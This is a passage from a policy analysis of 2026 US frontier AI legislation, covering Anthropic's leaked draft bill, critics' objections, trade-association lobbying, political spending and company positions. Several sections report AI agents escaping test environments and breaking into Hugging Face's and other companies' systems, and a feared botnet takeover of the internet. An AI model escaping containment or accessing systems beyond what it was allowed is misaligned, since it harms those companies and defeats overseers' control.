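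The draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending the model, so few alternatives would remain if Commerce decided not to go to court. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model first and argue with the developer afterward.

An incident like OpenAI's in July would be even harder to act on. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody had been hurt and the economic damage had been minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would easily pass the threshold. But to act before it happened, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the next escape would be far worse, and its best evidence might be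 an earlier escape that had done little harm.

### Compared with the FRONTIER Act

Critics of the draft mostly compared it with the July FRONTIER Act. The most detailed comparison is in Hashim's (2026) article for the AI news site Transformer, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a license from the Under Secretary |
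| Blocking a model | A federal court decides, if Commerce petitions | The Secretary of Commerce can issue an order |
| State laws | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides laws on the same three subjects |
| Updating the rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
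| Lab security | Has provisions on security protocols and on models that escape containment | Developers describe in their frameworks how they protect model weights |
| Automated AI research | Has provisions on its risks | Large developers report on risks from using models internally |

Hashim considered the draft better on the last two subjects. These advantages matter because a developer might lose control of a model, or have it stolen, long before releasing it. An evaluator that tested only finished products would also miss automated research, which happens inside the company. In the Framework, Anthropic wanted developers to protect their training systems as well as their model weights, guard against their own employees as well as outsiders, and regularly hire or assign people to try to break in.

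But Hashim thought the draft's weaknesses outweighed these improvements. He also thought a bill circulating in the fall should have been stronger, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had written theirs before most of the summer's incidents and employees' warnings.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, but a lax verifier could lose its license. Anthropic had described the same danger in June, so it is hard to explain why its draft left out the remedies.

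Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on X that the draft translated the Framework into legislative language for offices that had asked to see it, and did not include everything the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He agreed that a draft bill need not contain a company's ideal policy, but objected that lawmakers could treat this one as a template, and that Anthropic therefore seemed willing to accept its terms.

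#### Blocking a model

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from failing to block it. A judge would probably consider the second harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove a risk of catastrophe to win. The omission would matter most in a close case, where a developer could argue that Congress had told the court to give the listed harms special weight.

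Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Cimino replied that the federal government's national security authorities and export controls would remain. If so, the draft would not have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic in June. Cimino's reply did not answer the part of Calvin's objection that concerned the states.

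Cimino compared the court petition to how federal law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He said the bar should not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike most workplace hazards, might be impossible to undo. He noted that even in a workplace emergency, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

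In early December Amodei defended the court's role in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion does not have to follow a rigorous process and may approve things too easily, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be more careful and, in practice, often stricter.

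This is plausible, especially if the official in charge is friendly to the industry. However, a court can review only the petitions Commerce files, so the department would never have to justify a failure to file one. Judicial review also does not require the model to stay available while the court decides. Anthropic's own Framework had included the option of a provisional order followed by a court decision, which would have addressed much of Mowshowitz's objection while still protecting developers from arbitrary orders.

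#### Thresholds and updates

Cimino said Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law but that it was probably time to revisit them. Mowshowitz thought they had always been too high, and that they were a compromise with an industry that could frighten legislators with stories about what lower thresholds might cover. He thought the Hugging Face incident had changed the politics because lawmakers now had a real case to consider.

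Nat Purser of AVERI criticized the draft for combining preemption with fixed rules. She argued that if Congress overrode state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Under the draft, Commerce could not require evaluators to use a new testing method. The Framework had been more flexible, with a yearly review of which developers the rules covered and possible agency rulemaking, within limits on the agency's discretion.

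#### State laws

Cimino conceded most on preemption, saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. The draft already preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, along with ordinary liability for harm. He defended including some preemption, saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit regulation somewhere.

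Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino had given as the condition for overriding state law. The Framework's version of the condition strengthens this criticism, because the draft dropped the June proposals for rating evaluators and updating the rules, and so did not match, let alone exceed, the strongest measures in the Framework.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation, even though Anthropic had backed a Massachusetts bill to require it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, the company disagreed with Google and OpenAI over that bill, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

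#### Anthropic's motives

Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the administration had targeted it. He quoted Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

That explanation fits the court petition well. It could also explain the lack of licensing and rulemaking, because both would give more power to a department that had just used its authority against Anthropic. It does not explain the preemption clause, since states had not treated the company that way. Distrust of Commerce would not have to be selfish, because officials who could license evaluators could also choose weak ones, or threaten to revoke licenses to influence what evaluators reported.

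### Pacing the frontier

When Politico published the draft, Amodei had already proposed going further. In his September essay, he argued that AI companies had to slow how quickly they improved their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested developers could not reliably control what they were building.

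Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's, would follow.

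Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether some of these ideas could become law because they were so new. That explains why the draft omits them, but not why it also omits measures that Anthropic had proposed in June.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial competition but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of development could favor the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Unlike coordinated pacing, embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic even if no other company adopted them, so its commitment to them is better evidence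 that it meant what it said.

In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave what he called an early outline of possible legislation. It had five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Testing and auditing would be mandatory.
- Evaluators would work inside developers with employee-like access.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. In December Amodei described these as waiting periods that would slow the cycle in which AI improves AI.
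- The law would control the pace of frontier development, which in the December statement meant blocking models on safety grounds.

The draft bill already covered much of the first two proposals. Mowshowitz had warned that the government might see inside a company only through an evaluator the company had chosen. Embedded evaluators could fix this, one of the bill's worst weaknesses, but only if developers could not pick them or dismiss them for reporting bad news. A waiting period would impose a new kind of burden, because a developer could pass every test and still have to wait while a competitor abroad carried on.

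### The December statement

In a December post, Amodei replied to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong legislation. He promised that the company would support all five proposals and said that federal law should serve mainly as a floor. This was a clear change from the draft, which would have overridden state laws on three subjects.

He also took responsibility for the draft's mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic should not have made the language look like a complete bill, and that the text was too broad on preemption. He had told his staff to go ahead after congressional offices asked for a formal version of the Framework, but had not read the result. He said the draft was a quick attempt to be useful, not a serious push to pass a bill or even an opening position for negotiations on a 2027 law.

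Amodei described his work on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as an example of a serious push. He said he had spent hours a day on it for several weeks, written alternative versions of its structure and drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He later phoned the governor to repeat the company's cautious support. If the federal draft had been a comparable effort, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to lawmakers in Washington.

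The contrast makes it believable that Amodei had not read the draft. But he had authorized it, and in October the spokesperson told reporters that it represented policies Congress should act on, so it was not a private experiment by junior staff. Lawmakers who received it had good reason to think Anthropic would be satisfied if they passed something similar.

Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would write more bill text. He thought a looser framework might be more useful, because members of Congress could use parts of it in their own bills. A framework would also be easier to defend than a draft bill, because it would have no specific clauses for critics to call overbroad.

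### What the draft adds to an endorsement

A company's own draft bill shows which provisions it chose when nobody else controlled the text. When it endorses someone else's bill, it is supporting the bill as a whole. It may dislike half the provisions and still want the bill to pass, or support a weak bill because nothing better is available.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. The endorsement therefore showed little about what new burdens the company would accept. By contrast, Anthropic's federal draft would have let a court stop the company from releasing a model it wanted to sell, which is a much larger concession than anything in SB 53.

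The draft's omissions are also informative, but harder to interpret. Anthropic was guessing what Congress might pass, so it may have left out provisions it liked but thought could not pass. That would explain the missing preemption clause well, given Cimino's remark about reluctant members, but it is a poor explanation for the missing evaluator licenses and agency rules. Anthropic could have copied both from the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that carried the name of Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption. Most likely Anthropic either did not want Commerce to have that power or had not thought the draft through. Amodei's account of a rushed job supports the second explanation.

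The draft's confidentiality also makes it better evidence of what Anthropic wants than a public proposal would be. A company has more reason to sound tough in a policy paper that customers, employees and safety advocates will read than in text meant for a few congressional offices. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes that moved the text back toward the Framework, so its public position in December may reflect the criticism as well as its original plans.

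In the December statement, Amodei called for legislation but named no pending federal bill that he wanted Congress to pass. He said Anthropic would support bills that fit the five proposals and suggest amendments to those that did not. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, with its floor on state laws, will be an early test of that promise once the full text is public.

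## Trade associations, lobbying and campaign money

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill could blame the company directly. Companies can avoid this by letting a trade association make their unpopular arguments. They or their executives can also spend money to help elect politicians who share their views. Both the association's arguments and the campaign spending can differ from the company's own public positions.

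### Members and positions

Google and Meta belong to CCIA, according to CFO Dive, and *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that they also belong to NetChoice. BSA (2026) named 44 members in a July 10 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, including Microsoft and OpenAI but not the other three companies. Google and Meta were members of TechNet in January 2022, according to Tech Oversight Project (2024), and TechNet later announced that OpenAI had joined.

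The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told senators on ITI's behalf that its members had launched programs to help defenders use advanced models against hackers. His footnote gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs as examples, which implies that both companies are members. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, does not publish a full membership list.

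In the table, "not established" marks a gap in the evidence. The association may well have taken a position.

| Association | Confirmed members among the five | State moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Google, Meta | Argued for preemption | Not established | Not established |
| TechNet | OpenAI; Google and Meta as of 2022 | Supported a pause | Welcomed it without endorsing it | Welcomed it without endorsing it |
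| BSA | Microsoft, OpenAI | Not established | Welcomed it; wanted a say on audits and thresholds | Not established |
| ITI | Anthropic and OpenAI, by implication | On a Senate committee's list of supporters | Not established | Not established |
| NetChoice | Google, Meta | Supported | Welcomed it; objected to audits and data sharing | Not established |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Not public | Supported | Not established | Not established |

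The moratorium had the broadest support. NetChoice applauded the House version in May 2025. TechNet praised the short-lived deal between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn because a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. S&P Global (2025) reported that the Chamber still wanted a moratorium late in 2025, through the defense bill or an executive order.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including ITI, TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber and the Meat Institute. No bill appears on the list, but a stored copy dates from June 29, 2025, two days before the Senate voted on the moratorium, so it very probably lists the moratorium's supporters. It also includes Google and Meta, which had both declined to comment that month on reports that they were lobbying for the moratorium. The list is better evidence of their support than those anonymous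 reports, although it is the committee's account rather than the companies' own. Microsoft is missing, but so is INCOMPAS, the association that argued for the moratorium most openly. The list is therefore incomplete, and Microsoft's absence is only weak evidence that it did not support the moratorium.

In 2026 the associations became more careful, because the main bills now attached duties to preemption. NetChoice called the June draft "a great start" but wanted to change its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules, which it thought could expose trade secrets. On the day of the draft's release, BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive" and asked to comment on the thresholds, audits and reporting. These statements are friendlier than the Washington Examiner's report of industry opposition suggests, although NetChoice objected to the part of the draft that would have constrained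 developers most.

When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep talking to the sponsors, but it did not ask Congress to pass the bill.

The associations much more openly support bills that impose no duties on their members. CCIA (2026) explicitly supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose standards are voluntary. ITI welcomed the SANDBOX Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*.

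BSA's July letter gives the most detailed account of what an association would accept. BSA wanted Congress to override state rules on both the development and the use of AI, a broader override than the FRONTIER Act's clause. It accepted that some rules for frontier models might be appropriate if they covered only expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or advanced cyberattacks. It wanted incident reporting to be similarly narrow, and gave theft or unauthorized modification of a model's weights as an example.

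BSA's list of risks does not include loss of control. On a strict reading, its proposal would not have required OpenAI, a BSA member, to report the year's best-known AI accident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. BSA was not trying to excuse OpenAI, since it sent the letter 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident.

### Why an association can disagree with its members

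A trade association looks for a position that all its members can accept. ITI (2025) said in a footnote to a letter that it was "consensus-driven" and that the letter did not give "the position of any one company". But members can accept a position they do not like. Those with the most at stake tend to push hardest, and the rest may decide the issue is not worth contesting.

That letter, sent to congressional leaders in September 2025, opposed the GAIN AI Act as "overly broad". ITI argued that the bill would strain the office that licenses exports and handicap American chip companies against Chinese ones. Anthropic supported the bill. ITI also appears on the committee's list of moratorium supporters, while Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times. Anthropic's membership is clear only from June 2026, so it may have joined ITI after both disputes. If it was already a member,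 ITI was lobbying against its position on both proposals. Microsoft also publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, so if it belongs to ITI, the group opposed its position on that bill too.

OpenAI's difference with BSA is smaller. In September 2026 OpenAI supported mandatory independent audits for the largest developers. In its July letter, BSA had not asked for audits and had opposed requiring companies to send regulators information routinely, except perhaps narrow incident reports on frontier models. The two positions are compatible. But most of BSA's members sell business software and will never train a frontier model, so they have little reason to spend effort on an audit rule that only a few companies would face. A senator who heard only from BSA would not have learned that OpenAI would accept such a rule.

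Associations also protect their members from publicity. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, according to Broadband Breakfast. A CCIA policy manager made the request, so neither Google nor Meta had to put its name to it. The governor signed the bill.

This protection can also be useful against the White House. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that associations representing companies such as Google and Apple asked the President to reconsider. An association could make this request at less risk than Google, which could lose its own government contracts.

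### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption in the defense bill, CCIA published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. The paper estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Wagener wanted official budget estimates to count the savings, which would have let Congress use them to offset the cost of other legislation.

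About $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research had found that AI tools made workers 15% more productive, and he assumed that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. The government would save that much only if contractors passed on the whole gain through lower prices.

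The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year alone. Federal revenue has averaged 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect $114 billion of that increase. Smaller amounts for the nine earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

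Penn Wharton projected the effect of AI, and Wagener mistakenly attributed all of it to preemption. CCIA's table adds the entire gain to the official GDP forecast and labels the result GDP "With Federal Preemption". The comparison therefore assumes that if states keep their laws, AI will add nothing to that forecast for ten years. In the text, Wagener claimed only that adoption would probably "slow significantly". Penn Wharton published its projection in September 2025, when states were free to regulate AI and had already enacted more than a hundred AI laws that year, so its projected 1.5% gain presumably did not depend on Congress stopping them.

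Penn Wharton also made a rough estimate that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but warned that it was too early to be confident. That estimate covers all of AI's effects, while CCIA's tax figure for preemption alone is 40% higher.

If preemption were responsible for a tenth of AI's effect on GDP, which would still be a lot for one law, the extra revenue would fall from $561 billion to $56 billion, or less than $6 billion a year. If preemption did not speed up adoption at all, both the extra revenue and the $39 billion would be zero, because they depend on the same assumption.

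The revenue also depends on how much AI raises growth and who earns the money. *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (Axios, 2026) describes a Yale team's model in which a slow AI boost barely changes federal revenue in 2030. Rapid growth would bring in $216 billion more that year, even with a smaller share of income going to workers. That is far above the $47 billion that CCIA projected for 2030, so CCIA's tax figure is not absurdly large. But if AI is going to grow that fast anyway, the Treasury will get most of the money whether or not Congress overrides the states.

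This would matter most if Congress spent the savings in advance. Wagener's suggestions included a $2,500 "AI dividend check" for every adult citizen. If Congress sent the checks and the savings never came, deficits would grow by nearly $600 billion.

Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the savings much lower, at up to $269 billion. By November he had reduced the assumed productivity gain from AI tools from 25% to 15%, which cut the contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion. He had also changed how he projected GDP, which raised the projected tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. Neither version measured how much state laws slow adoption, which is the one thing preemption could change.

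Even if the estimate were sound, it would not apply to the FRONTIER Act. CCIA assumed that Congress would override state laws aimed at AI in general. The July bill would override them on only three subjects, and Representative Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in force.

### Lobbying reports

Federal lobbying totals reveal little about whether a company supports or opposes a particular AI bill. Each company reports one quarterly sum for all its lobbying. For Google, Meta and Microsoft, that sum covers taxes, antitrust and privacy as well as AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other matters before Congress. Comparing the five companies' totals for 2025 and 2026 would mostly show which are larger and have more kinds of business. Trade associations file their own reports, which do not break down spending by member.

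### Political committees

Campaign money is easier to interpret because the committees say which candidates they want to elect. Most are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The November 2025 sums below come from Lau and colleagues, and the February 2026 sums come from Lau and Frame.

| Committee | Named donors | Amount | Stated aim |
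|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale of Palantir, personally | $125 million | Elect candidates friendly to AI and oppose state regulation |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | Elect AI-friendly state candidates nationwide |
| META California | Meta | Not reported | Elect Californians who prefer innovation to strict regulation |
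| Forge the Future Project (Republicans) and Making Our Tomorrow (Democrats) | Meta | $65 million campaign | Elect AI-friendly state candidates, beginning in Texas and Illinois |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Fund super PACs for candidates who want stronger AI regulation |

Former Representatives Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, launched a super PAC for each party to counter Leading the Future. They hoped to raise $50 million.

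Meta's spending is the clearest evidence in the table because the money is the company's own and the spending matches its complaints about state rules. Meta said little in public about the moratorium, but it was willing to spend tens of millions of dollars to influence state legislative elections. If Congress does not stop states from regulating AI, electing friendlier state legislators could have a similar effect.

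Brockman co-founded OpenAI, but his gift to Leading the Future was personal. OpenAI is not among the donors that Lau and colleagues named, so the gift should not count as a company position. The donation is still relevant to how far lawmakers should trust OpenAI's support for regulation, because a founder has more influence over a company than an ordinary employee.

In November 2025, Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill would have made developers publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. The FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI later supported, would impose similar duties. Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws, and its affiliate Build American AI announced $10 million in advertising for a single federal rule that would override them. A donor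 could consistently oppose Bores and support a federal bill with the same duties. It is less clear whether the donors would accept strict federal duties, since Lau and colleagues described the group as generally opposed to AI regulation.

Neither Google nor Microsoft is among the named donors to any of these committees, though the lists are incomplete. Most of their known political activity on these bills has been through their trade associations.

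Anthropic, one of the largest known donors to the nonprofit Public First Action, gave it $20 million, a sixth of what Leading the Future's network had. The donation fits Anthropic's support for regulation, but it has also paid for a simpler message than the company's own. In February 2026, Public First Action, which can make its own decisions about advertising, spent $300,000 in New Jersey on ads that supported Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic has never opposed all preemption, and its draft federal bill, which Politico published eight months later, would have overridden state laws on three subjects.

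## How company positions changed after the AI incidents of 2026

A company's support for regulation is more credible if it lasts through bad news, and frontier developers faced several damaging incidents in 2026. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests. These incidents caused no mass casualties, so they only partly show how the companies would behave after a disaster. But they happened close enough together to compare each company's position in the spring with its position in the fall.

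### From Mythos to the July disclosures

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and that the model found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. The same skill could help attackers. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

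President Trump's executive order of June 2 also relied on voluntary cooperation. An earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order allowed only 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the change the industry's "latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight". So two months after Mythos, the industry as a whole was still resisting stronger federal rules.

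About two weeks after the order, the administration stopped relying on cooperation and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Officials had asked Dario Amodei to withdraw both models, but he refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify it. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it responded to the controls by shutting off all public access. The Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Lau and colleagues reported that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

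At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted organizations. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman called this a departure from the company's "preferred" method.

The incidents disclosed in July involved the models' own behavior. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that an agent it had been evaluating was the intruder. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues reported that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Between the Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosures, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms signed a letter arguing that society might need the option to "buy time" to address the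 risks.

### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

In a May interview summarized in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane still suggested that companies needed "light regs" and government contracts. He also suggested that a new kind of public-private body might have to manage the relationship between companies and government. OpenAI supported efforts to align state laws around California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

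On September 9 OpenAI asked for much stronger measures. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable models. Some of these requests had already appeared in an OpenAI policy blueprint.

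The post does not mention Hugging Face, but one of OpenAI's proposals in it would have applied to the company's own conduct in that incident in July. Lehane wanted developers to notify an organization promptly, in writing, if a model under development or evaluation got past its security controls without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data.

Lehane named no federal bill in the post, but he expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Six days later, the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act.

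He was more specific about California, where he endorsed four bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have most of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Create a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks | Organizations seeking the designation |
| AB 1405 | Set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for minors' companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, probably including OpenAI |
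| AB 1864 | Require screening under federal standards for gene synthesis | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of the equipment |

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which bills. Companies rarely admit publicly to changing their minds about a bill, so the admission is useful evidence, but OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, so the company could influence only the governor's decision. Three of them mainly regulate other organizations, and OpenAI had already built some of the protections that the fourth, SB 1119, would require.

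Lehane also listed the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI supported. OpenAI's reported disagreement with Anthropic over that bill may have ended, or OpenAI may have supported audits in principle but not how often the bill required them.

### The weekend of September 12

Three days after OpenAI's post, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. Other AI executives responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within an hour, Elon Musk of xAI, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details "need working through".

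None of the replies that Berkowitz quoted named a bill, and agreeing that development should be slower commits a company to very little until someone defines "slower". David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

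This was a reasonable challenge, and both companies had partly met it. Anthropic had promised to bring in embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Altman said in an interview released that Saturday that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a post on X, but a company can have several reasons for a delay and may cite the most flattering one.

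### Google, Meta and Microsoft

It is hard to measure how much Google's position changed. In a 2025 submission, Google asked for preemption and a national framework but proposed no duties for frontier developers. Hassabis's post was more favorable to limits on development than anything in that submission, but it was a short comment on an essay, and Hassabis is a scientist who does not run Google's lobbying.

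Meta changed its position least. In July it signed an open letter with Microsoft and more than 20 other companies asking the administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

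Zuckerberg then proposed a voluntary accord as an alternative to legislation, after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump on September 29. The final one-page accord called for developers to adopt four layers of safety controls but contained no penalties or deadlines (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Trump and the executives who signed it left open the possibility of a law, agreeing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

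Microsoft's position is the least clear. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies raising alarms about AI safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch, but the company did not sign the accord. It may have found the text too weak or too strong, or wanted more time to read it.

Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also at the lunch. Their companies probably signed, since Stan said only that Microsoft and Amazon had declined. Signing would have helped Trump argue that mandatory rules were unnecessary, though it would be consistent with asking for them.

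| Company | Position before the July incidents | Position by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary federal cooperation; state laws aligned around a common baseline | Mandatory national rules; support for parts of the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic | Mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous models | The same, plus limits on the pace of development |
| Google | Preemption and a national framework; voluntary testing | Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's essay |
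| Meta | Opposed state rules and reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | A voluntary accord, with legislation possible later |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium; voluntary testing | Raised safety concerns; did not sign the accord |

### The response in Washington

Trump rejected the executives' warnings. On September 14 he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious about new rules, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

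At the September 29 event, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the deal for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill.

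On the same day, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, up from 21 days in his July bill ten weeks earlier. Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

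The incidents changed what members of Congress proposed much more than what they passed. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, but their sponsors had already been working on them. The Senate negotiations sped up in September and then stalled. No frontier safety bill appears to have passed either chamber as a result of the incidents.

By early December the proposals had become stronger still. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws:

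- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte had not formally joined it.
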